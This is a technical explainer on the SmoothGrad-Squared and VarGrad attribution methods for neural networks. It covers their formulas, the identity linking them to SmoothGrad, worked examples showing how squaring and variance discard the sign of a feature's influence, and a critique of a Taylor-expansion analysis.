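# SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad: attribution by the size and the variance of noisy gradients

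## Gradient maps, noise averaging and the two variants

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Each gives every feature of the input a number (in a colour photograph, the features are the red, green and blue values of each pixel), and users generally take a large number to mean that the feature mattered for the prediction. For both methods, a program makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and computes for each copy how steeply the model's output changes with each feature. For each feature, SmoothGrad-Squared is the average of the squares of these slopes across the copies, and VarGrad is their variance. Both are based on SmoothGrad, a 2017 method that takes the plain average.

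### Scores and gradient maps

An image classifier computes one number for each class and predicts the class with the highest number. To explain a prediction, we take one of these numbers, usually the one for the predicted class, and treat it as a function of the input, with the network's weights fixed. We call this function the score, $f(x)$, where $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is the input. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528.

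The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ moves by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. If it equals 4, raising $x_i$ by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.04; if it equals −4, the same step lowers the score by about 0.04. These changes are approximate because the derivative is the slope at one point, and the slope may differ a short distance away. The gradient map, also called a saliency map or sensitivity map, is the list of all $d$ partial derivatives, one per feature. For an image, it can be drawn as a picture. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass.

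A linear model's gradient map is easy to interpret because it consists of the model's weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses the example $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ at every input. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input. It can also mislead for a reason unrelated to noise. A feature may have raised the score to a plateau, where its derivative is close to zero although its overall effect is large. This is usually called saturation.

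### Why the maps look noisy

Gradient maps of image classifiers tend to look noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) show one for a photograph of a gazelle, and its bright pixels only roughly match the regions a person would pick out. They conjecture that the noise appears because the derivative fluctuates sharply over changes to the image too small to be meaningful, though they allow that the map may be accurate and the network may really rely on scattered pixels. To illustrate the conjecture, they added a single noise vector with standard deviation 0.01 to an image and recorded the derivatives for one pixel's three colour values along the straight line from the original to the noisy version. The derivatives changed significantly, even though a human cannot tell the two ends of the line apart and the network classified every image on it correctly.

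This is less surprising given that most such networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The score is therefore made up of linear pieces, and its slope jumps where they meet. Ordinary training rewards correct scores but does nothing to keep the slope steady.

Later and parallel work has identified other causes of the noise. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that gradients in standard feedforward ReLU networks increasingly resemble white noise as depth increases, and that residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers, suffer from this far less. That analysis concerns networks before training. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) trace part of the grain to max-pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest value in each small window and so sends the gradient back to a single position,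 leaving a checkerboard pattern. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling in a ResNet-50, a common image network, the fine-grained content of the gradients dropped. An untrained ResNet-50 with max-pooling showed much the same pattern as a trained one. After they filtered out the fine grain, the gradient still predicted small changes in the score almost as well.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, favor the first possibility, that the grain is real. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply their ReLU-like units bend, and sharper bends consistently gave grainier gradient maps. They argue that a method that smooths the map explains a smoother substitute for the network, and they measure the distance between the two as an "explanation gap". The two accounts conflict less than they seem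 to, because pooling layers and ReLU units are both parts of the function that computes the score, so the grain is a true property of that function's slopes. It is doubtful, though, whether the slope at one exact point is worth knowing.

Fine detail can dominate a gradient even when it contributes little to the score. In the one-feature score $f(x) = \sin x + 0.01 \sin 100x$, the second term is a ripple one hundredth the height of the first and would be hard to see on a plot. The derivative is $\cos x + \cos 100x$, where the ripple is as large as the main wave. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, state that in general, differentiation amplifies each component of a function in proportion to its frequency, and averaging over noise counteracts this by damping the high frequencies.

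### SmoothGrad

If the slope at a point is erratic, the average slope in a neighbourhood may be more informative. SmoothGrad estimates that average by sampling. With $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ standing for independent draws of Gaussian noise, each with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, its value for feature $i$ is

$$m_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \epsilon_k).$$

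In the ripple example at $x = 0$, the main wave and the ripple each contribute 1 to the plain derivative. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and very many samples, the main wave still contributes 0.999 to $m$, but the ripple contributes only about 0.000004.

Averaging the score itself over Gaussian noise around the input gives a smooth function, even when the network has kinks. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, under mild conditions, SmoothGrad converges to the gradient of this smoothed score as the number of samples grows, because the order of averaging and differentiating doesn't matter. The equality requires signed gradients, so it fails if one takes absolute values before averaging.

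The user has to choose the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of samples $n$. Smilkov and colleagues express $\sigma$ as a fraction of the range between the largest and smallest input values. They found that 10 to 20 per cent best balanced a clean map against keeping the structure of the image, though the ideal level varied between images. Beyond 50 samples they saw little further change. They judged the maps by eye, using an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, because they had no correct map to compare against.

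### The two variants

SmoothGrad-Squared squares each partial derivative before averaging:

$$q_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \epsilon_k)\right)^2.$$

VarGrad is the variance of the same derivatives, that is, their mean squared distance from the SmoothGrad value:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \epsilon_k) - m_i\right)^2.$$

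*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which applies these methods to weather-forecasting networks, gives VarGrad in this form. $q_i$ and $v_i$ are never negative, whatever the signs of the slopes.

A simple identity ties the three quantities together. Write $g_k$ for the derivative at the $k$-th noisy copy, drop the index $i$, and multiply out the square:

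$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_k^2 \;-\; 2m\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_k \;+\; m^2 = q - 2m^2 + m^2 = q - m^2.$$

Hence

$$q_i = m_i^2 + v_i.$$

For each feature, the SmoothGrad-Squared value is therefore the squared SmoothGrad value plus the VarGrad value. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, already write VarGrad as the mean squared gradient minus the squared SmoothGrad value. The identity follows from the algebra of averages, so it holds exactly for any finite set of samples and any kind of noise, provided the variance is calculated by dividing by $n$. Many statistics packages divide by $n - 1$ instead, which makes every VarGrad value larger by the same factor but doesn't change the ranking of features.

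Suppose that four noisy copies give the derivatives 3, −1, 2 and 0 for some feature. (The numbers are invented.)

| Noisy copy | Derivative | Squared derivative | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | $m = 1$ | $q = 3.5$ | $v = 2.5$ |

These values satisfy the identity, since $3.5 = 1^2 + 2.5$. Most of the SmoothGrad-Squared value for this feature comes from the variance of the four slopes. In a linear model, the variance contributes nothing, because the derivative is the weight $w_i$ at every noisy copy, so $m_i = w_i$, $q_i = w_i^2$ and $v_i = 0$.

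In the ripple example, at $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 0.05$, the three values are $m \approx 0.999$, $q \approx 1.498$ and $v \approx 0.500$. The ripple has vanished from SmoothGrad, but it accounts for a third of SmoothGrad-Squared and practically all of VarGrad. Mehrpanah and colleagues' frequency analysis gives a formula by which noise also damps high frequencies in the squared average, and they use it to explain why SmoothGrad-Squared maps look smoother at higher noise levels. Under their formula, the ripple would almost completely disappear from $q$. It remains in this example because squaring removes the signs that let opposite slopes cancel in a plain average.

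The maps also differ in scale. Doubling the score doubles $m_i$ but quadruples $q_i$ and $v_i$, so it makes sense to take the square roots of $q_i$ and $v_i$ before comparing the maps. The values to compare in the table are then 1 for SmoothGrad, roughly 1.87 for SmoothGrad-Squared and roughly 1.58 for VarGrad. The gradient of a smoothed model would only double with the score, so VarGrad cannot be an estimate of it, although Sarpong and Commey describe both VarGrad and SmoothGrad that way.

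### Computing all three at once

Since all three maps use the same derivatives, one run is enough:

1. Choose $\sigma$ and $n$, and set up two running totals, $A$ and $B$, each with one entry per feature and all entries zero.
2. Draw fresh Gaussian noise for every feature and add it to the original input.
3. Run the network on the noisy copy and compute the gradient map $g$ with one backward pass.
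4. Add $g$ to $A$, and add the square of each entry of $g$ to $B$.
5. After $n$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, compute $m = A/n$ and $q = B/n$, and then $v_i = q_i - m_i^2$ for every feature.

Computing one map or all three takes $n$ backward passes. The additions and squarings add negligible computation, and the extra memory is one more array the size of the input. Because the maps share the same samples, differences between them cannot come from different random draws. When the gradients are large and nearly constant across samples, the subtraction in step 5 takes the difference of two almost equal numbers, and rounding errors can swamp the result. In that case, it is better to store the individual gradients or update the variance after each sample.

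VarGrad can also be used to estimate the sampling error of SmoothGrad's $m_i$, which is roughly $\sqrt{v_i/n}$. Increasing the number of samples from 50 to 200 therefore only halves the error, which is consistent with the diminishing returns that Smilkov and colleagues saw by eye.

Step 3 can use methods other than plain gradients. Smilkov and colleagues also averaged noisy maps from Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a line from a blank reference image to the input, and from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass. The squared and variance versions also work with these maps, and the identity still holds.

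### Where the methods came from

All three methods came out of Google within about a year, and Been Kim is an author of all the papers that introduced them. SmoothGrad had its own paper in 2017. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) defined VarGrad in a couple of lines of *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a short workshop paper about whether explanations change when the network's weights do. They call it "a variance analog to SmoothGrad", thank Jaime Smith for the idea in their acknowledgements, and give no argument for why a variance should explain a prediction. Seo and colleagues noted the missing argument the same year and tried to supply one.

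SmoothGrad-Squared began as software. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) named it and called it "an unpublished variant" of SmoothGrad, noting that it was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code but is not described in the SmoothGrad paper. Anyone who ran that code with its default settings was therefore making SmoothGrad-Squared maps, perhaps under the label SmoothGrad. The current version of the code, the *Saliency Library* from Google's PAIR research team, still turns on an option called "magnitude" by default in its smoothing function, and uses 25 noisy copies and a noise spread of 0.15. Other libraries have different defaults. Hooker and colleagues used 15 copies for each of the three methods. Their printed formulas for SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared leave out the division by the number of copies, which again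 changes the scale but not the ranking.

Muzellec and colleagues call SmoothGrad-Squared "SquareGrad". "VarGrad" is also the name of an unrelated technique, introduced in *VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020), for estimating gradients in variational inference, a way of fitting approximate probability distributions.

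## How squaring and taking the variance remove the sign

The sign of SmoothGrad shows whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the score. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are never negative, so they don't show this direction. VarGrad also loses the size of the average slope.

### An example with three features

The score

$$f(x) = x_1x_2 + 3x_3$$

is enough to show both losses. We explain it at the input $x = (2, -1, 0)$ with noise level $\sigma = 0.5$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, and the derivative with respect to $x_3$ is 3 everywhere. If $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ stand for the noise in the first two features, the slopes at a noisy copy are

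$$-1 + \epsilon_2, \qquad 2 + \epsilon_1, \qquad 3.$$

The noise averages to zero and has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. With very many copies, SmoothGrad is therefore $(-1, 2, 3)$, SmoothGrad-Squared is $(1.25, 4.25, 9)$ and VarGrad is $(0.25, 0.25, 0)$.

The third feature has the steepest slope but ranks last under VarGrad, with a value of exactly zero, because its slope never varies. The other two tie at 0.25, although one slope is twice as steep as the other. The slope for $x_1$ varies only because $x_2$ does, and the slope for $x_2$ only because $x_1$ does, so each feature's VarGrad value comes from the noise in the other.

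### Two symmetries

If we replace $f$ with $-f$, every slope changes sign at every noisy copy, so every direction of influence reverses and $m$ becomes $-m$. The squared slopes and the slopes' squared distances from their mean stay the same, so $q$ and $v$ don't change.

When a model chooses between two classes and the score is a probability, the two probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients are exact opposites. The SmoothGrad-Squared map for "malignant" is therefore identical to the map for "benign", and so is the VarGrad map. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, advise geoscientists to explain the rejected class as well as the predicted one. With two class probabilities and an unsigned map, the second explanation would add no information.

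Adding a linear function $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d$ to $f$ raises the derivative for feature $i$ by $a_i$ at every noisy copy. The average $m_i$ rises by the same amount, so the distances from the average, and therefore $v_i$, do not change. VarGrad therefore cannot recover even the size of a linear effect. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) uses a linear model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. SmoothGrad-Squared gives the two investments 1.1025 and 100, while VarGrad gives both zero, as it does for every feature of any linear model.

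For any score and any list of $d$ numbers, we can add a linear function to the score that makes SmoothGrad equal to that list without changing VarGrad, so a VarGrad map is compatible with every possible SmoothGrad map. Seo and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to reach a related conclusion, that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. Adding a linear function is a more elementary argument that doesn't require a smooth score and holds exactly for any finite set of noisy copies. It also covers ReLU networks, since a direct connection from input to output adds a linear function to any network.

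SmoothGrad-Squared does respond to an added linear term, because $q_i$ becomes $(m_i + a_i)^2 + v_i$. One choice of $a_i$ has no effect on it, though. If $a_i = -2m_i$, the average slope turns from $m_i$ into $-m_i$, and its square is the same as before. So for any model and any feature with a nonzero average slope, there is another model with the opposite direction of influence for that feature and exactly the same two unsigned maps. Changing the 3 in the example to −3 is such a case, and so is adding $2x_1$:

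| Score | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2 + 3x_3$ | (−1, 2, 3) | (1.25, 4.25, 9) | (0.25, 0.25, 0) |
| $-x_1x_2 - 3x_3$ | (1, −2, −3) | (1.25, 4.25, 9) | (0.25, 0.25, 0) |
| $x_1x_2 - 3x_3$ | (−1, 2, −3) | (1.25, 4.25, 9) | (0.25, 0.25, 0) |
| $x_1x_2 + 2x_1 + 3x_3$ | (1, 2, 3) | (1.25, 4.25, 9) | (0.25, 0.25, 0) |
| $x_1x_2 + 300x_3$ | (−1, 2, 300) | (1.25, 4.25, 90,000) | (0.25, 0.25, 0) |

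The two unsigned maps together give the size of each average slope but not its sign. Their difference, $q - v$, is $(1, 4, 9)$ in the first four rows, so the average slopes have sizes 1, 2 and 3. All eight combinations of signs remain possible, and narrowing them down requires information beyond the two maps.

### Slopes that average to zero

Sometimes the averaged gradient has no sign to remove. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$ at the origin, the slopes at a noisy copy are $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_1$, which are positive as often as negative. SmoothGrad is therefore zero for both features, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both equal $\sigma^2$, or 0.25 at the noise level used above.

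SmoothGrad's value of zero correctly reflects the lack of a consistent direction, since raising $x_1$ raises the score when $x_2$ is positive and lowers it when $x_2$ is negative. But it misses the features' influence, because moving both by 0.5 changes the score by 0.25. The unsigned maps show this influence, but their value equals the variance of the noise that the user chose, so doubling $\sigma$ quadruples it.

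Engineers who study how simulation outputs depend on their inputs encountered this cancellation long before researchers explaining neural networks did. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) survey their methods in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*. One of these, the Morris method, computes the mean and standard deviation of the slopes for each input variable. It samples random points across the whole range of the inputs, whereas SmoothGrad stays near one input. Analysts take a high mean as a sign of strong overall influence and a high standard deviation as a sign that the variable interacts with others or has a nonlinear effect. Because positive and negative slopes can cancel in the mean, later work added the mean absolute slope, and Kucherenko and Iooss prefer the mean squared slope. Analysts in this field use the standard deviation, the analogue of VarGrad, alongside a mean. They would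 not use it alone to rank variables by importance, since it would give $3x_3$ a score of zero even though that term affects the output.

Statisticians face a version of the same problem when they look for the combination of features that an outcome depends on. If the outcome depends on $x$ only through one weighted sum, every gradient is a multiple of the list of weights, and the average gradient reveals the weights unless the multiples average to zero. They average to zero when the outcome is the square of the weighted sum and the inputs are symmetric around zero. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023) use a remedy in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*. They average the table of products of slopes, in which the entry for features $i$ and $j$ is slope $i$ times slope $j$.

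SmoothGrad-Squared is the diagonal of such a table, computed over noisy copies of one input. The off-diagonal entries have signs. In the three-feature example, the entry for $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 6, while $x_1$ has −2 with $x_2$ and −3 with $x_3$, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ push the score the same way and $x_1$ pushes it the other way. Replacing $f$ by $-f$ leaves the table unchanged, so we can't tell from it which features raise the score and which lower it. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the table would have about 23 billion entries.

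### The order of squaring and averaging

People often speak of "squared gradients" without saying when the squaring happens. Three different operations go by that description.

- **Squaring one gradient** uses no noise. For each feature, it gives $(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$ at the original input, which ranks the features exactly as the absolute value of the derivative does.
- **Squaring after averaging** gives $m_i^2$. Slopes of opposite sign cancel before the square, and the ranking is the same as for the absolute value of SmoothGrad.
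- **Averaging after squaring** gives $q_i$, the SmoothGrad-Squared value. Nothing cancels.

At $x = (2, -1, 0)$ the distinction hardly matters: the first two operations give $(1, 4, 9)$ and averaging after squaring gives $(1.25, 4.25, 9)$. It matters a great deal where slopes change sign. For the score $x_1x_2 + 0.2x_3$ at the origin, again with $\sigma = 0.5$, the results are:

| Operation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
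|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring one gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Squaring after averaging | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Averaging after squaring | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The third feature goes from first place to last. Because $q_i = m_i^2 + v_i$, the last two rows always differ by the VarGrad value. In their retraining experiments, Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single gradient gave only a small gain, so squaring alone cannot explain how well SmoothGrad-Squared did.

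In a colour image, squaring the derivatives ranks individual colour values in the same order as taking their absolute values, but it can rank whole pixels differently. Suppose one pixel has derivatives 3, 0 and 0 in its three colours and another has 2, 2 and 0. Adding absolute values ranks the second pixel higher, 4 to 3, while adding squares ranks the first higher, 9 to 8. Taking the largest of the three values, a common convention, gives the same pixel ranking either way.

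Averaging absolute slopes also prevents cancellation, and it gives large slopes less weight than averaging squares does. Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, use this average and then filter the features by the variance of their slopes. Features whose variance reaches a chosen percentile keep their full value, and every other feature is multiplied by its variance. They reason that the gradients of important features swing more strongly between negative and positive. The three-feature example does not fit this reasoning, because the slope of the strongest feature, $x_3$, has zero variance. At the 85th percentile, the threshold used in the paper's illustrations, the filter multiplies the average for $x_3$ by zero and removes it from the explanation.

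### The argument from photographs

Smilkov and colleagues concluded that whether to show the gradient's sign depends on the data. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient indicates support for the class. On ImageNet photographs, they found that absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest this may be because many recognition tasks don't depend on colour or lighting, so the sign depends on context. For example, the gradient would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a darker one.

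We can test the argument with a toy score, $(b - o)^2$, the squared contrast between the brightness $o$ of the ball and the brightness $b$ of the background. For a dark ball with $o = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, the derivative is −1.2 for the ball and 1.2 for the background. For a white ball with the two values exchanged, the score is the same and both derivatives change sign. More generally, any network that gives the same score to a photograph and its negative must have opposite gradients on the two. The premise is therefore sound, and we would learn little about balls from the signs collected over many photographs of them.

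The sign is still informative within one photograph. The negative derivative on the dark ball means that darkening the ball would raise the score, not that its pixels count against the class "ball", though a map coloured red and blue is easily misread that way. Together, the opposite signs on the ball and background show that more contrast would raise the score, and they separate the ball from its surroundings. SmoothGrad-Squared loses this distinction, giving 1.52 for both ball and background with $\sigma = 0.1$. VarGrad gives 0.08 for both, and would still give 0.08 if the ball faded into the background completely.

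Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value to measure a feature's contribution to the score, but this doesn't work for dark objects. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, tested whether the gradient's sign is useful in natural images. They split ordinary gradient maps, without noise averaging, into a positive and a negative part. They painted pixels black in the order of the positive map, or white in the order of the negative map, and recorded how often the network kept its original prediction. A smaller area under the resulting curve means that painting the chosen pixels changed the prediction more often. They used four types of network and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

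The signed maps beat the absolute-value map in all six combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the area fell from 0.23 to 0.11 for black and from 0.22 to 0.12 for white. With ConvNeXt, the most accurate network in the study, it fell from 0.49 to 0.37 for black and from 0.46 to 0.37 for white.

This result is partly a consequence of how the test works. Blackening a pixel with a positive derivative should lower the score, but the absolute-value map also selects pixels with negative derivatives, where blackening should raise it. Still, the derivative describes only tiny changes, so its sign might not have predicted the effect of painting a pixel fully black or white. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that signs in photographs are noise.

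Whether signs help also depends on the task. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) compares versions of one method with and without absolute values on MNIST. The version without them did best at digit flipping, which aims to turn one digit into another by removing pixels and so requires the direction of each pixel's effect. The version with absolute values did better at finding the pixels whose removal changes the output least, which requires only the size of each effect.

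The signs in a SmoothGrad map may be unreliable, which is a better argument for unsigned maps of photographs than colour and lighting. Hooker and colleagues report that on many images the mean gradient appears much smaller than the mean squared gradient, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad nearly coincide. The comparison should be between $m_i^2$ and $q_i$, which have the same units. If $m_i^2$ is a small share of $q_i$, the signs in the SmoothGrad map are unreliable. For example, when the true average slope is a tenth of the standard deviation of the slopes, an average over 15 copies has the right sign only about 65 per cent of the time, if its sampling error is roughly normal.

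The colour argument was about how to display a finished map. It supports taking the absolute value of SmoothGrad, where gradients of opposite sign can still cancel in the average before the absolute value is taken. It doesn't justify squaring the gradients before averaging them, or using their variance.

### Features with a fixed meaning

A photograph can show the same thing in different colours and lighting, but a higher income or blood pressure means the same thing in every row of the data. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods, and 19 of them called the sign of a feature's contribution critical. One described a loan denial that they would have trusted if the explanation showed a past bankruptcy contributing to the denial, but not if it showed the bankruptcy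 counting against it. SmoothGrad-Squared could give the bankruptcy the same score in both cases, because squaring removes the sign.

Ancona and colleagues left absolute-value maps out of their comparison because such maps cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Mamalakis and colleagues list the inability to distinguish signs among the problems geoscientists had overlooked. They trained a network to decide whether circular or square frames cover more of an image, so each type of frame counts for one class and against the other. One method gave all the frames in an image the same sign, and its maps had a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 with the known answer, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for a related method that separates the signs.

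Having signs was not sufficient, though. In their two main examples, SmoothGrad was mostly negative in one image and mostly positive in the other, so it did not separate the frames either. (They caution that a slope and a contribution are different quantities, which makes the comparison with the known answer indirect.)

Medical scans are images, like photographs, but their brightness has a physical meaning, like the values in a table. Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, adapted SmoothGrad to a network that outlines lesions in brain scans. Lesions are bright in FLAIR, one of the two types of scan they used, and dark in the other. In FLAIR scans the maps were positive inside a lesion and negative around it, so a brighter lesion in darker surroundings would raise the lesion score. A radiologist would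 expect this, but a squared map could not have confirmed it. The dark-ball problem does exist between the two types of scan, but the user knows which type each map belongs to.

The sign of a gradient is easy to misread. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025), a study of networks that outline blood vessels, describes a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) with a negative gradient as pushing the prediction towards "background". Strictly, increasing the voxel's brightness would push the prediction that way. If the voxel is already dark, its present value may well support "vessel". *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) more cautiously treats the meaning of the sign as unclear in advance for every method it compares except SmoothGrad-Squared, which gives no negative values.

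## The Taylor-expansion analysis of VarGrad and its gaps

VarGrad ignores the average slope. At a 2018 workshop, Seo and colleagues analyzed what it does depend on by expanding the gradient in powers of the noise. They correctly concluded that VarGrad depends only on second and higher derivatives of the score, although their formula lacks some terms. They also concluded, wrongly, that SmoothGrad doesn't smooth the gradient. Their own formula for SmoothGrad is enough to show that it does.

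### Expanding the slope in powers of the noise

It is easiest to start with a score that has a single feature. Write $g(x)$ for its slope at $x$, so that $g = f'$. Taylor's theorem expresses the slope at a noisy copy through the derivatives of $g$ at the original input:

$$g(x+\epsilon) = g + g'\epsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}g''\epsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}g'''\epsilon^3 + \tfrac{1}{24}g''''\epsilon^4 + \dots$$

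On the right, $g$ and its derivatives are fixed numbers, and only the powers of $\epsilon$ differ between copies. The mean and variance over very many copies therefore depend only on $g$, its derivatives and the averages of these powers. The odd powers average to zero, because positive and negative draws are equally likely. For Gaussian noise, $\epsilon^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$, $\epsilon^4$ to $3\sigma^4$ and $\epsilon^6$ to $15\sigma^6$.

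SmoothGrad is the mean, so only the even powers remain:

$$m = g + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 g'' + \tfrac{1}{8}\sigma^4 g'''' + \dots$$

VarGrad is the variance of the gradient across the noisy copies. The first term of the expansion, $g$, is the same for every copy, so it doesn't affect the variance, just as the slope of an added linear function didn't in the previous section. For small noise, the largest remaining term is $g'\epsilon$, whose variance is $\sigma^2 (g')^2$. Since $g$ is the first derivative of the score, $g'$ is its second derivative.

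### The two theorems

With many features, the expansion has a term for every combination of derivatives. Let $g$ now be the slope in one chosen feature $i$, and let $s = (s_1, \dots, s_d)$ list how many times to differentiate $g$ with respect to each feature. Write $D^s g$ for that derivative at $x$, $\epsilon^s$ for the product $\epsilon_1^{s_1}\cdots\epsilon_d^{s_d}$, $s!$ for $s_1!\cdots s_d!$, and $|s|$ for the sum of the entries of $s$. Let $E$ be the average over infinitely many draws of the noise.

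Theorem 1 of Seo and colleagues concerns SmoothGrad:

$$m_i \approx g + \sum_{\substack{2 \le |s| \le l \\ \text{all } s_j \text{ even}}} \frac{D^s g}{s!}\,E[\epsilon^s] + R.$$

Theorem 2 concerns VarGrad:

$$v_i \approx \sum_{1 \le |s| \le l} \left(\frac{D^s g}{s!}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(\epsilon^s) + R'.$$

The paper writes the second formula as three separate sums because the variance of $\epsilon^s$ takes a slightly different form when every entry of $s$ is even. The number $l$ sets where the expansion stops, and the paper gives upper bounds for the remainders $R$ and $R'$. The sum in Theorem 2 starts at $|s| = 1$, so $g$ itself does not appear.

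Both theorems assume that the score has $l+2$ continuous derivatives on a ball that contains the original input and all its noisy copies. In Theorem 1, $l$ must be at least 2, and in Theorem 2 it must be even. There must be enough copies for sample averages to be close to their expected values.

The ball has to be large, because a noise vector with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ features has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For a 224 by 224 colour image and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is about 39, although no single colour value moves far. The remainder bounds use the largest derivative anywhere in the ball, so they may be very loose for images.

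### The squared length of a Hessian row

The terms of Theorem 2 with $|s| = 1$ each involve one further derivative of the slope. The derivative of $\partial f/\partial x_i$ with respect to $x_j$ is the entry $H_{ij}$ of the Hessian, the table of the score's second derivatives. Since every $\epsilon_j$ has variance $\sigma^2$, these terms add up to

$$v_i \approx \sigma^2 \sum_{j=1}^{d} H_{ij}^2.$$

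The sum is the squared length of row $i$ of the Hessian. For small noise, VarGrad therefore gives a high value to a feature whose slope changes quickly when the input moves. Sarpong and Commey likewise write that VarGrad highlights features whose gradient is locally unstable.

One entry in the row, $H_{ii}$, is the feature's own curvature, which describes how the slope for feature $i$ changes with feature $i$ itself. The others are interactions, which describe how that slope changes with other features. In a large image the row has 150,527 interaction entries. VarGrad squares and adds all the entries in the row, so a high value could come from a few strong interactions or from very many weak ones.

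SmoothGrad-Squared does keep the gradient. If we square the expansion of the slope and average it, everything up to order $\sigma^2$ is

$$q_i \approx g^2 + \sigma^2\left(\sum_{j} H_{ij}^2 + g\,\Delta g\right),$$

where $\Delta g$, the Laplacian of $g$, is the sum of its second derivatives, one for each feature. The term $g\,\Delta g$ comes from multiplying $g$ by the quadratic part of the expansion. It also appears in $m_i^2$, so it cancels in $q_i - m_i^2$, which leaves the Hessian row as it should. As the noise shrinks, $q_i$ approaches the squared gradient, while $v_i$ goes to zero in proportion to $\sigma^2$. The statement that only higher derivatives matter is therefore true of VarGrad and false of SmoothGrad-Squared.

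The score $f(x) = 3x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + 10x_3$ makes the difference visible. Its slopes are $6x_1 + 4x_2$, $4x_1$ and 10. The rows of its Hessian are $(6, 4, 0)$, $(4, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0)$, with squared lengths 52, 16 and 0. The formulas are exact here because the score is quadratic, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ they give:

| Input | Gradient | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 10) | (13, 4, 100) | (13, 4, 0) |
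| (5, 0, 0) | (30, 20, 10) | (913, 404, 100) | (13, 4, 0) |

The gradient and the SmoothGrad-Squared map change completely between the two inputs, but the VarGrad map is the same at every input for this score.

If the noise level differs between features, the approximation becomes $\sum_j \sigma_j^2 H_{ij}^2$. The VarGrad value for one feature then depends on how much noise the user adds to the other features.

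### What independence from the gradient means

Seo and colleagues claim more than their theorem shows when they write that "the result of VarGrad is not related to the saliency map". The value of the gradient at $x$ doesn't appear in the theorem's formula, but the two maps can still be closely related, because a model's first and second derivatives often depend on the same weights.

In the extreme case of logistic regression, VarGrad ranks the features exactly as the absolute value of the gradient does, although the gradient is absent from the formula in Theorem 2. The model computes a weighted sum $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$ and passes it through an S-shaped function $p$ to get a probability. The slope for feature $i$ is $w_i$ times the slope of $p$, which is the same for all features. VarGrad therefore equals $w_i^2$ times a number that all features share, so both methods rank the features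 by $|w_i|$.

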